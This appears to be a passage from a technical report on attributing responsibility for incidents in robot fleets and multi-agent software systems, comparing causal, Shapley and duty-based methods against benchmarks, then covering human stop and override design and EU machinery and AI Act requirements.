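In the warehouse case, the joint cause has two members and no other variables need to be held fixed, so A and B each have a degree of responsibility of ½. N's failure to halt the aisle has a degree of 1, and cart C has 0. If M would have halted the aisle, the role change also has a degree of 1, because leaving the role with M would have prevented the injury.

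The last step is to compare these grades with the duty register. Du and Chen report duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as courts do in negligence cases. The table is based on the assumptions that a timely halt would have stopped the carts, that N had accepted the role, and that a signal from an entrance sensor had reached N.

| Principal | Act or omission | Degree | Breach of duty? | Finding |
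|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | Pushed the pallet | ½ | Yes, a person stood where it could fall | Culpable |
| Cart B | Pushed the pallet | ½ | Yes, for the same reason | Culpable |
| Cart C | Never reached the pallet | 0 | No | Not involved |
| Whoever gave C its order | Ordered a third push | 0 | Yes, if the register forbids assigning a load twice | Breach that made no difference |
| Robot N | Did not halt the aisle | 1 | Yes | Culpable |
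| Governance layer | Moved the role from M to N | 1 if M would have halted the aisle, otherwise 0 | Only if N had not passed its check | Culpable only with both a breach and a degree above 0 |
| Supervisor | Responded after 90 seconds | 0 if ten seconds was already too late | Yes | Breach that made no difference |

The register names the person who has to answer for each culpable machine. A program that only passes on a dangerous command can also score 1, because blocking the command would have prevented the harm. Du and Chen mark such a program as a conduit so that readers don't mistake it for the source.

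If M would have halted the aisle, the degrees in the table add up to 3. The total can exceed 1 because each degree measures how close one principal's conduct came to deciding the outcome, not that principal's share of a whole, and several principals can each have been decisive. In the 6–5 election, for example, the six degrees of 1 add up to 6.

Engineers will probably find this measure the most useful, because it shows that repairing N alone would have prevented the injury, while repairing A alone would not. Chockler and Halpern suggest also using it to measure fault tolerance, by calculating each component's degree of responsibility for the system working. In a robust system, no component has a high degree. When N halts the aisle in time, its halt gets 1, because nothing else would have protected the worker. If a second monitor sent its own halt at the same time, each halt would get ½,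 and the worker would still be safe if one monitor failed.

The measure is less suitable for comparing how badly the parties behaved. If ten carts had each pushed hard enough to tip the pallet, each would get a degree of 1/10, although none would have behaved better than A. The check on duties reduces this problem, because a party that breached a duty is culpable if its degree is above 0, however small.

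### Declaring the variables

Chockler and Halpern observe that the equations for a problem are usually obvious but the choice of variables may not be. This choice can decide who wins a dispute. Suppose B's vendor adds the variable "B pushed and A did not" to its description of the accident. The pallet then falls if A pushes or if this variable is true, which is physically accurate. The variable was false in the accident, and Halpern's definition allows the vendor to keep it false while removing A's push. The pallet then stays up, so A's push becomes a cause by itself, and B's push is no longer part of any cause.

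Halpern builds the same case with the lightning and the match, and defends the result. In his view, someone who adds such a variable shows that she cares only whether the lightning was responsible. Adding one is reasonable for a scientist with a particular question, but B's vendor could do the same to clear its own cart. Audita removes most of the choice of variables by creating one for each verified message, one for each unmet duty and one for the outcome. People still decide which duties exist and what the robots must send, so the operator and vendors should agree on both before an accident.

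How much responsibility the role change gets depends on the same choice. Suppose M really was faulty and would have missed the worker too. If an investigator treats that fault as a fixed fact, the role change gets 0, because keeping M in the role would not have prevented the incident. If she treats the fault as something else she can change, a working M in its old role would have halted the aisle, so the role change and the fault are a joint cause with ½ each. Under Audita's rule the answer is 0, because M had no duty left to breach when the pallet fell.

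### Dividing a loss

An insurer who has to split a payment needs shares that add up to the whole. The usual tool is the Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies how to share the gains or costs of cooperation. The insurer imagines correcting the parties' conduct one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each party with the improvement that occurs at its turn. The share of party *i* is its average over all the orders:

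shareᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of parties, S is any group without *i*, and v(S) is 1 if correcting that group would have prevented the injury and 0 if not.

A, B and N can be corrected in six orders. Correcting N is the step that prevents the injury in four of them, all except the two in which A and B are both corrected first, so N's share is 4/6. Correcting A is the step that prevents it only in the order B, A, N, so A's share is 1/6, and B's is the same. The following table assumes that M would also have missed the worker, so the role change has no effect.

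| Measure | A's push | B's push | N's missing halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday test (would the harm have happened anyway?) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | ½ | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | ¼ | ¼ | ¾ | 1¼ |

The Banzhaf index gives every group S the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Here it would assign the parties 125% of the loss in total. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) lists this over-blaming as the index's main fault. It also restates a known theorem that the Shapley value is the only method that distributes exactly the total, treats equal contributors equally and never lowers a party's share when that party's contributions grow.

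On a loss of $120,000, A's and B's vendors would each pay $20,000 and N's vendor $80,000. These shares depend on who else is in the calculation. If M would have halted the aisle and the insurer includes the governance layer, that layer and N each get 5/12, and A and B each get 1/12. The share of N's vendor falls to $50,000, although its robot did the same thing and N's degree of responsibility would stay at 1. Every party therefore has a reason to bring in others. The Shapley value also does not reflect duties, so an insurer should first decide whether parties that broke no rule belong in the calculation.

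*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that degrees of responsibility can be compared across incidents, while Shapley-type values compare the parties within one incident. The paper also points out that a Shapley-type value takes into account every group that could have changed the outcome, whereas the degree does not. In its example, three players all have a degree of ½, although one belongs to two such groups and the others to only one.

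Triantafyllou and colleagues study teams that make a sequence of decisions, with earlier choices affecting later ones. They measure the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and the result its behaviour produces on average, then divide that gap among the team's members. This method suits an operator reviewing a month of fleet performance better than an investigator examining a single accident. They show that a robot's Shapley share of the gap can grow after its behaviour improves, which would make the share a bad basis for bonuses or penalties.

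In an invented example, two carts, A and B, share an aisle and can make ten deliveries an hour if both drive well. B drives badly, and the total falls to two. If A takes a detour, the total is four however B drives. When A stays in the aisle, the carts are eight deliveries short of ten, and A's Shapley share of that shortfall is one. When A takes the detour, the shortfall drops to six but A's share rises to three, because the detour would be a mistake if B drove well. An operator who charged vendors by Shapley share would therefore charge A's vendor more for a detour that doubled the deliveries.

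Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids this effect, but it leaves part of the gap unexplained. None of the methods they compare has every property they want. One of these properties, which they call Blackstone consistency, would suit any investigation. It requires that a party not receive more blame merely because the investigator is unsure how the robots behave. The name comes from the jurist Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

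### What people could have known

Courts often need to consider what a person knew before acting, which the degree of responsibility leaves out. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the person considered possible beforehand, weighted by their probabilities:

blame = Σ (probability of situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

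In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The measure of blame applies to people, not to carts. Suppose the site safety manager approved N as a monitor, believing it would miss one person in 100, and the aisle would have closed without that approval. If a person enters and a cart pushes, the approval is decisive only when N misses that person, so the manager's degree of blame is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. But if the check that the register required would have shown that N misses half the people, the degree of blame rises to 0.5 relative to what the manager ought to have known.

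Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction for a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about the side effect, the doctor's degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the literature documents the danger and that the doctor should have checked. Legal theories have used the beliefs a person actually had, those the person should have had, and even those the person held after the event. The formula does not determine which to use. It also leaves out intentions and alternative actions, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgements.

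When several parties contribute to an incident, judging each one separately can leave nobody to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so each can truthfully say that his restraint would have changed almost nothing. The vendors of carts A and B could each make the same excuse, since the other's cart would have tipped the pallet anyway.

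Friedenberg and Halpern reply that the group could have coordinated, and that its blame depends on how much this would have helped and what it would have cost:

group blame = (reduction in the probability of harm) × (*K* − extra cost) / *K*

The number *K* sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose a shared list of claimed loads would have cut the chance of a double push from 90% to 10%, at a cost of 10 with *K* = 100. The vendors' joint blame is the reduction in risk, 0.8, multiplied by a cost factor of 1 − 10/100, or 0.9, which gives 0.72. Friedenberg and Halpern divide group blame by the Shapley value, so each vendor gets 0.36 if neither could have set up the list alone. The method's weak point is that nothing in the accident determines *K*. With *K* = 20, the joint blame falls to 0.4. The number is therefore less useful to a court than the reasoning that each vendor's excuse fails if the cost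 of coordination was low.

### Uncertain models and software that does not replay

All these measures compare the accident with something that did not happen, so they depend on a model of what would have happened. A halt after half a second might stop the carts in time on a dry floor but not on a wet one, which would change N's degree from 1 to 0. If the investigator cannot find out whether the floor was wet, she should run the model for both cases and report that N's degree depends on the floor's condition.

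Even a better physical model of an incident would not fully settle who was responsible. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that there must be more to causation than the equations, and adds assumptions about what normally happens. People may disagree about what is normal on a farm or in a family. In a fleet, the duty register settles part of the question in advance, because it specifies that a monitor halts the aisle when a person enters. But the choice of duties matters a great deal. When Du and Chen changed the duties and kept the causal facts fixed, findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of incidents.

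Software with learned behaviour may respond differently when an investigator replays an incident with the same inputs. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) notes that most research on actual causation assumes a deterministic world, in which a repeated situation always has the same result. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) extends the definition of actual causation to models without this assumption, so the concept of a cause still applies. In practice, though, an investigator can't establish the cause from a single replay.

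Du and Chen get exact replays by fixing the software version, the learned parameters and the random starting values. They also run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server, because simultaneous jobs change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and with it the rounding. Where a vendor's system does not allow this, they run the incident *n* times as it happened and *n* times with the suspected cause changed. They report the cause only if the observed risk falls by at least:

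δ + 2 √( ln(4/α) / 2*n* )

Here δ is the smallest reduction in risk that counts, and α is the maximum chance of reporting a cause when the true reduction is smaller than δ. With δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the observed risk must fall by about 40 percentage points if each version is replayed 100 times, or by 19 points if each is replayed 1,000 times.

This rule protects the accused but misses some real causes. It could also reward a vendor whose software is hard to replay, because it would be harder to prove anything against that vendor's robots. An operator can reduce this advantage by requiring vendors to keep a replayable copy of every version they install. Du and Chen also report how many of the replayed actions match the recorded ones. If few do, the software under test is no longer behaving like the software in the accident, and the investigator should not rely on the result.

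### When an insider makes an innocent party a cause

Du and Chen describe a subtler way to implicate A than programming B to respond dangerously to A's messages. In this attack, an insider at B's vendor does nothing harmful. Suppose a third cart is speeding, and a worker will step into its path if either A or B is parked in the way. A parks there, as its rules allow. B would normally park there too, and the worker would be hurt with or without A. The insider keeps B away, so the injury depends on A alone and A's degree of responsibility is 1.

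Improving the record or the replay cannot prevent this, because the finding is true. The worker would have been safe without A. The insider's cart is not a cause of the injury, since the worker would still have been hurt if the cart had been parked in its usual place.

Audita separates involvement from culpability. A principal is culpable only if its own verified messages or omissions breached a duty, judged by the information it had received. Other principals' claims about it do not count as evidence. Du and Chen prove that, under such duties, no group of insiders can make a principal culpable if that principal followed its rules. The verdict still lists Cart A as involved, but not as having breached any duty. Du and Chen's guarantee would be of little use to Cart A's vendor if an insurer divided the loss by degree of responsibility alone.

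The investigator can also find out who made A decisive. Each vendor declares reference behaviour for its robots beforehand, such as that of the approved software. She reruns the incident with B following its reference behaviour and finds that the injury no longer depends on A. Du and Chen call this result a blame-shift certificate. It identifies the change in B's conduct that made A decisive and includes a grade for B, calculated with the same formula. B is culpable of framing A only if that change also breached a duty. Without this condition, a robot that stopped for a good reason could be wrongly blamed if the stop delayed another robot and led to an accident.

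The protection for rule-following principals means that some harmful mistakes go uncondemned. Du and Chen state this as a theorem about any auditor, human or machine, who relies only on the record. If a robot can follow its rules and still make a mistake, no such auditor can both clear all rule-following conduct and condemn every wrong answer that causes harm. Suppose N receives no signal from the entrance and has to depend on its own camera. It runs the approved software correctly, the software finds nobody, N sends no halt, and a worker is hurt. N's answer was wrong, but N followed every rule that the record can be used to check, so an auditor who never condemns rule-following conduct must clear it.

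An auditor could close the gap only by deciding whether a person was visible in N's images, which is the task N had to perform. Someone would have to look at the video or compare it with data from another sensor. A verdict that N breached no duty therefore does not mean that N is fit to watch an aisle. To establish whether N is fit, the operator has to test it on footage in which people have already marked every worker.

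## How well responsibility attribution performs in tests

Researchers need incidents where they already know who was responsible to test a method of attributing responsibility. Few robot accidents qualify, so most of the evidence comes from software agents, whose failures are easy to record and repeat. These agents are programs built on language models that work together to plan, search the web or write code.

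### Failure logs of software agents

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled each log with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then asked a language model to identify both from the logs. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best for the step, at 14.2%. With this accuracy, an investigator would find the right robot about half the time but would usually pick the wrong decision.

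A judge can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly split it in half and choose the half that contains the error. *DoVer* (2025) improved the instructions for reading the whole log and used the newer model GPT-5, but accuracy in identifying the step with the error stayed around 20%. *DeFA* (2026) tested the step-by-step method with three models, and Du and Chen tested all three methods with one model, Qwen2.5-72B.

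| Test on Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *DoVer*, whole log at once, GPT-5 | not compared here | about 20% |
| *DeFA*, step by step | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| Du and Chen, three methods | 41–51% | 26–34% |

The instructions and models differ between the rows, so the table doesn't show steady progress. In the *DeFA* test, the judges came within three steps of the label about 60% of the time. That may be close enough for a programmer looking for a bug, but in a fleet, a message three steps away may have come from a different company's robot.

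Some of the errors may be in the labels. *DoVer* also rechecked the labels and considered whether another step could be justified when a log contains several attempts at the task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label each of 486 failed runs and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Agreement was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 for programming runs that averaged 120. At the message rate assumed earlier, a fleet of 100 robots sends 5,000 messages a minute, so experts may disagree even more about a fleet accident.

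By design, most of these logs also record failures that an agent caused. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent had not caused the failure. This makes sense for a test of finding errors, but it leaves out the cases where a court most needs to know that nobody was responsible.

### Training on planted errors

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers also create failures by planting an error in a successful run, which means they know the label in advance. *AgenTracer* (2025) used planted errors and replays of failed runs to train a fairly small model, which beat large commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures made by planting errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), it includes only errors that turned a success into a failure.

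Planting an error can leave traces that reveal it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game. A simple program that looked only at the words in each step, without comparing steps, found the planted error in every run. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 58.8%. The way the error was planted also made the agent's written reasoning stop at the error in almost every run.

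Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9. The trained models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. A fleet test could have the same flaw if engineers introduced every fault through a maintenance command, because a method could score well by looking for that command.

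The mix of failures can also decide which method looks better. On a set of 163 failures, a program that read one step at a time and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3%. The program scored higher on planted errors (65.7% to 48.1%), but GPT-4.1 scored higher on natural failures (54.5% to 20.0%). The scoring rule also affects the comparison. On another set, blaming every agent scored 49.2% under a rule that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

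### Methods that rerun the failure

A judge that only reads a log cannot check whether another decision would have prevented the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps everything before a chosen step fixed, has the model make that decision again, and runs the task to the end many times. Shah defines the cause as the latest step where deciding again still significantly changes the outcome. If an agent is tricked into issuing a refund, this rule identifies the decision to refund as the cause, not the later command that carried it out.

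Shah tested the method only on two small artificial models. In one, a failure required two steps to go wrong together. The Shapley values for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the correct total of 0.91. The method does not cover tools with real side effects. This is a serious limit for robots, because an investigator cannot repeat an accident in which a robot pushed a pallet onto a worker, and has to use a simulation or a staged copy instead.

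*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a suspect step and reruns what follows. On tasks in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing, this turned a substantial share of failures into successes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that when a task cannot be rerun, *CausalFlow* predicts what would have happened.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found no reported measurement of how closely a replay matches the original run for any of the replay methods they reviewed. They showed why this matters with a simulated system whose tools fail at random. They saved its state at 24 points and restored five copies from each. The copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The differences arose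 because the saved state omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers, and they all disappeared when the researchers saved that too.

The final score was the same in every case, so comparing only the endings would have missed the problem. In the warehouse, five matching replays are therefore not enough to show that cart A tipped the pallet. An investigator must first replay the accident unchanged and compare the result with the record.

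### Audita on a team of software agents

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner divides the work, three solvers each produce an answer, an aggregator combines the answers, and a verifier checks the result. The researchers planted faults and generated three sets of 480 cases, one of which they used for development.

They measured the distance between a method's reported degrees of responsibility and the true ones. Their published figures for the simulated robots are consistent with a scale that first adjusts each set of degrees to add up to 1. On this scale, 0 is a perfect match and 1 means that the method blamed only the wrong parties. If carts A and B are equally responsible and a method blames only A, the error is 0.5. Because of the adjustment, a method could give both carts a degree of 1 instead of ½ and still get a perfect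 score.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its check on duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The judge did badly mainly because it could name only one responsible agent. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, since the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had done its duty. The aggregator's position was much like that of robot N, which should have halted the carts. Du and Chen report that joint failures made up 95–98% of the failures in each set, but their count for one set is 43 of 47, or 91%.

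However, the comparison with Shapley values unfairly favours Audita. The correct answers treat a party that broke no rule as not culpable, and Audita checks duties, whereas the Shapley values were calculated without considering them. Audita's improvement came from this check, since without it Audita did no better than changing one step at a time. A fairer test would apply the same check to the Shapley values before comparing the two methods.

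Audita's lead over Shapley values is also small compared with the variation between the three sets. When the team included a weaker language model, Shapley values were more accurate, with an error of 0.041 against Audita's 0.111. The results support checking duties and allowing several culprits, but they don't show that Audita's formula is the best way to grade them.

### CulpaBench

Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a collection of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents in a facility with several machines. They based its causal patterns on 42 public records of robot accidents, including reports from US workplace safety agencies. Eleven of the records involved a single wrong command. Another eleven involved a missing safeguard, such as a machine nobody had locked before repairs, and seven involved a machine that started unexpectedly during maintenance.

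None of the 42 accidents in Du and Chen's records had two causes that were each sufficient alone, like the double push by carts A and B. Du and Chen took that pattern from law and philosophy. It may become more common as fleets grow, but the records cannot show how common.

The table gives the average error over 300 simulated incidents of each kind. The judge read the whole log at once.

| Pattern | Audita | Judge | Changing one step | Shapley values |
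|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, each sufficient | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| The same log, but a lockout blocked one command | 0 | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A command halted before it could do harm, then a harmful one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| A required halt that nobody sent | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| An error passed along a chain of commands | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.303 | 0.433 | 0.452 |

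The top two patterns have identical logs and differ only in whether the second command had any effect. A method that uses only the log must produce the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong. This is a good reason to record commands and their effects separately, whichever method an investigator uses.

The judge had the largest error on the mathematics problems but did better than Shapley values on this test. As in Xu and Gao's audit, the ranking depends on which failures the test contains.

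Audita's perfect score shows that the software now applies its definition of responsibility correctly, but not that investigators or courts would agree with that definition. Du and Chen used the same definition to calculate the correct answers, although they wrote separate software to do so. Comparing the two programs exposed a mistake in Audita, which had been discarding halt commands even when a badly timed halt caused the harm.

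The test with no culprit may be the most relevant to innocent vendors. In 300 simulated accidents, an outside event caused the harm and no robot, program or person contributed. Audita blamed nobody, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, with all three ways of reading the log, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". Audita's task was easier than this suggests, because no message in the record led to the harm, so it had no candidates to consider. The judges also ran on an open-weight model from 2024, and stronger models may do better. The result is still a good reason not to let a language model decide alone whether anyone was at fault.

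Du and Chen then froze the software and tested 74 incidents of a new kind, in which a robot strikes a worker during maintenance because nobody sent the required halt. Audita identified the missing halt every time. The method of changing one step at a time always assigned blame to the robot that moved, which had broken no rule. When the list of suspects left out the party that had failed to act, the language-model judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs. An investigator who uses a language model should therefore give it the duty register, not only a list of the machines that sent messages.

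### How far the results carry over to physical fleets

All of Audita's results come from one preprint, whose two authors built the method, the robot benchmark and the main tests. They have not tested Audita on physical robots. Their simulator reproduces movement exactly but leaves out the forces between objects in contact, and whether one cart can tip a pallet alone depends on those forces. They name adding them as a next step.

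Audita also loses its advantage when nobody can rerun the incident. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a simplified version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41–51% for the judges, and the right step in 32.1%, compared with 26–34%. A warehouse whose vendors refuse to supply replayable software will probably get results closer to these than to the perfect score on CulpaBench.

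The accuracy figures also apply only to a fixed set of duties. Changing the duties alone changed the findings of culpability in most incidents, so a carelessly written register of duties could do more damage than a poor method of calculation. Any published accuracy figure should include the register used to calculate it.

Computing time is a smaller problem. Audita needed 0.92 seconds for eight possible causes and 62 seconds for 14. If the time keeps doubling with each extra candidate, 20 causes would take a little over an hour and 24 about 18 hours:

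62.1 s × 2⁶ ≈ 66 minutes

62.1 s × 2¹⁰ ≈ 17.7 hours

An insurer can wait that long after a serious injury, but an operator that wants to examine every near miss cannot. The warehouse accident has fewer than eight candidates, but a collision involving dozens of drones could have far too many for an exact calculation.

Some evidence suggests that the verdicts help with repairs. When Du and Chen could change only one thing in the simulation, following Audita's verdict prevented 2.4 times as much harm as a random change. An experienced engineer's choice would be a harder comparison than a random one.

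### What a convincing field test would need

An independent laboratory could run the test in a real warehouse, with carts from at least two vendors, a dummy in place of the worker and light boxes on the pallets. The operator and vendors would agree on the duty register before the first run. The laboratory would then stage double pushes, missing halts, failed role transfers and blocked commands, and keep the answers from the investigators. It should plant faults in several ways so that no single trace reveals them. It should also include unstaged near misses, have several experts judge each one independently, and report how often they disagree.

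For staged incidents, the laboratory can find the causes by repeating them. It can remove A's push, then B's, then both, and see when the pallet still falls. Suppose it runs each version 20 times and uses Du and Chen's rule for software that does not replay exactly, with the same settings as before. The smallest fall in risk that would count as proof is:

0.1 + 2 √( ln(80) / 40 ) ≈ 0.76

Twenty repeats are enough if two pushes nearly always tip the pallet and it almost never falls without them. A wet floor or a badly stacked load would require more.

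Before using a software replay, the laboratory should decide how far an unchanged replay may differ from the real movements, then compare the two. Some incidents should also include influences that the record doesn't capture, such as one cart reacting when another moves the pallet.

Several groups should investigate the same incidents. One group could use ordinary logs, another the signed record, and a third the signed record with Audita's verdict. A current language model should also receive the same record and duty register. The RoboTIPS exercise did not include such a comparison.

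The test also needs accidents that are nobody's fault, such as a shelf that collapses although everyone followed the rules. Carts should be working nearby so that the method has innocent candidates to rule out. If it blames nobody in any of 60 such accidents, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it would make a false accusation in fewer than about 5% of similar cases. The laboratory should report false accusations separately from missed causes. A method that misses one cause in ten could still help engineers with repairs, but a court could hardly rely on one that blames an innocent vendor that often.

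## Giving people a working way to stop or redirect the fleet

An investigator can assign responsibility only after something has gone wrong. To prevent an injury, a person or a machine has to stop or redirect the robots in time. Whether this works depends on who can give the command, how quickly it takes effect and what else it does to the fleet.

### The levels at which a person can act

A fleet needs several kinds of override because there may be no single point from which a person could control all of it. In a drone swarm, the group's behaviour results from all the drones following fairly simple local rules. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviews the literature on drone swarms in disaster response and concludes that human control over a swarm is "necessarily distributed and multi-layered". People have to control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and when a decision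 goes to a human. After a flood, for example, drones can search and map on their own while people decide whom to rescue first and how much risk the rescuers should take.

Longo's scheme divides control among different people. The mission commander sets the objectives and the acceptable risk, the operator watches the swarm and intervenes, and the interface engineers determine how much uncertainty the operator can see. Longo's report supports having several levels of control, but it is a narrative review without experiments, so it can't show which arrangement works best.

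The table applies the idea to the warehouse. The stopping delays assume a cart moving at 2 metres a second, a signal that takes up to half a second and two seconds of braking. The other delays are rough assumptions.

| Level | Who holds it | Delay after the person acts | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one robot | Anyone beside it; the supervisor | 2 s with a button on the robot, 2.5 s by remote command | Other robots queue behind it or keep pushing a shared load |
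| Stop a zone | Anyone at the zone's entrance; the supervisor | 2.5 s | Stopped carts can block an exit |
| Stop the whole fleet | The supervisor; the shift manager | 2.5 s, but longer for drones, which have to land | All work ends, and staff have to check the robots before a restart |
| Redirect a robot | The supervisor, through the planner | 5 to 30 s | The robot may keep moving meanwhile, and its new route can conflict with another robot's |
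| Veto an action | The supervisor, before the action starts | None, because the robot waits for approval | Jobs queue, and a busy person may approve them without looking |
| Change the mission or its limits | The fleet engineer; the site safety manager | Minutes to days, including tests | The change affects every robot, including those that were working well |

Stopping a cart requires less knowledge than redirecting it. A worker who merely suspects danger can press a button, but a supervisor who sends a cart down another aisle has to know the aisle is clear. The operator should therefore let many people stop robots and only a few restart or redirect them.

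A veto is useful only if the person has time to think. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the UN weapons talks as saying that an operator who reflexively approves each recommended strike exercises little judgment. In a warehouse, the operator could reserve vetoes for rare actions, such as lifting a load over a walkway.

### How much time a stop takes

The distance a cart covers before it stands still has two parts:

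distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

For a cart at 2 m/s, with a signal delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 1 m/s²:

2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 1 + 2 = 3 metres

The half-second is a cautious figure for an indoor network. Qin and colleagues assumed delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds in their simulation.

A person's delay soon adds more to the cart's stopping distance than everything else combined. If a supervisor responds after 90 seconds, the cart travels 180 metres before the response and another three before it stops. If the supervisor takes the full ten seconds allowed in the duty register, it still travels 23 metres.

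The worker in the accident could walk from the aisle's entrance to the pallet in four seconds. A monitor that detects the worker within its half-second limit can stop the carts in 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3 seconds, with one second to spare. If the same detection went to the supervisor, he would have that one second to read the alert, understand it and press the button. The carts must also stop before the pallet passes its tipping point, because stopping them afterwards won't keep it from falling.

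A stop can wait for a person only if:

time until harm ≥ detection + human response + signal + braking

This comes to 13 seconds with a ten-second response and 93 seconds with a 90-second response. A cart must therefore stop automatically for a person in the aisle, an obstacle or a pallet that another cart is already pushing. The cart's own sensors or a nearby monitor must trigger the stop without waiting for a distant server. A person can deal with slower problems, such as a cart routed to a bay that will close in five minutes, or a planner that keeps sending two carts to the same pallet.

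The monitor's one-second margin is easy to lose. If a wet floor halves the carts' deceleration to 0.5 m/s², they need five seconds to stop, and the worker reaches the pallet first. At 1 m/s on the same floor, they would again stop within three seconds, after 1.5 metres. The fleet should therefore slow down whenever its brakes are less effective, even if nobody is in sight.

A robotaxi at 50 km/h covers 1.25 kilometres in 90 seconds, so remote assistance cannot prevent a collision in traffic. It is suitable when a taxi has already stopped or slowed down and needs advice on how to continue.

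### Choosing a safe state

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 uses the power to brake in a controlled way, then cuts it. Category 2 brakes the same way but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

For a cart carrying a tall load, category 1 is usually better, because cutting the power at full speed could make the brakes grip so hard that the load falls off. A cart that holds its load with a powered gripper may need category 2 for ordinary stops. If the emergency stop cuts the power, springs or a mechanical lock have to keep the gripper closed. Category 0 would make a flying drone fall.

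Drones also can't stay in place for long. A drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs low, and one with fixed wings has to keep moving. If twenty drones all fly home when someone stops the mission, they may collide on the way, so each needs to be assigned its own altitude and landing place beforehand.

The safe state can also depend on what has just happened. Pulling over is normally sensible for a driverless taxi after a crash, but the Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian when it pulled over. After hitting a person, a taxi should stay where it is until someone has confirmed that nobody is under it.

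### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a "supervisory function" where relevant (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2026). This function sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor, who can use it only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. A supervisor who wants to send a cart to a different pallet has to do so through the planner. The cart must still perform its safety functions by itself when it carries out a remote order, and it must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. The July 2026 changes to the AI Act did not delay the regulation, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*.

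This text permits remote actions, including a stop, only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. Read literally, this means the supervisor could not use the remote stop after a camera failure, when it might be needed most. A designer can avoid this problem by making the cart stop automatically whenever the view or a protective device fails.

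The Regulation's general rules on stopping require most machines to have an emergency stop, which must be available at all times and serve only as a backup to other safeguards. Releasing the device must not restart the machine. Where machines are designed to work together, a stop control must also be able to stop the others if their continued operation could be dangerous. Carts A and B needed this kind of linked stop, but the Regulation exempts travelling from all of these rules and instead requires the driving system to slow down and stop safely with every load, speed and floor the manufacturer allows for. A vendor whose carts push pallets by driving against them could therefore argue that it need not link their stops. The operator should settle in the contract whether the stops must be linked.

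Article 14 of the AI Act is broader. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

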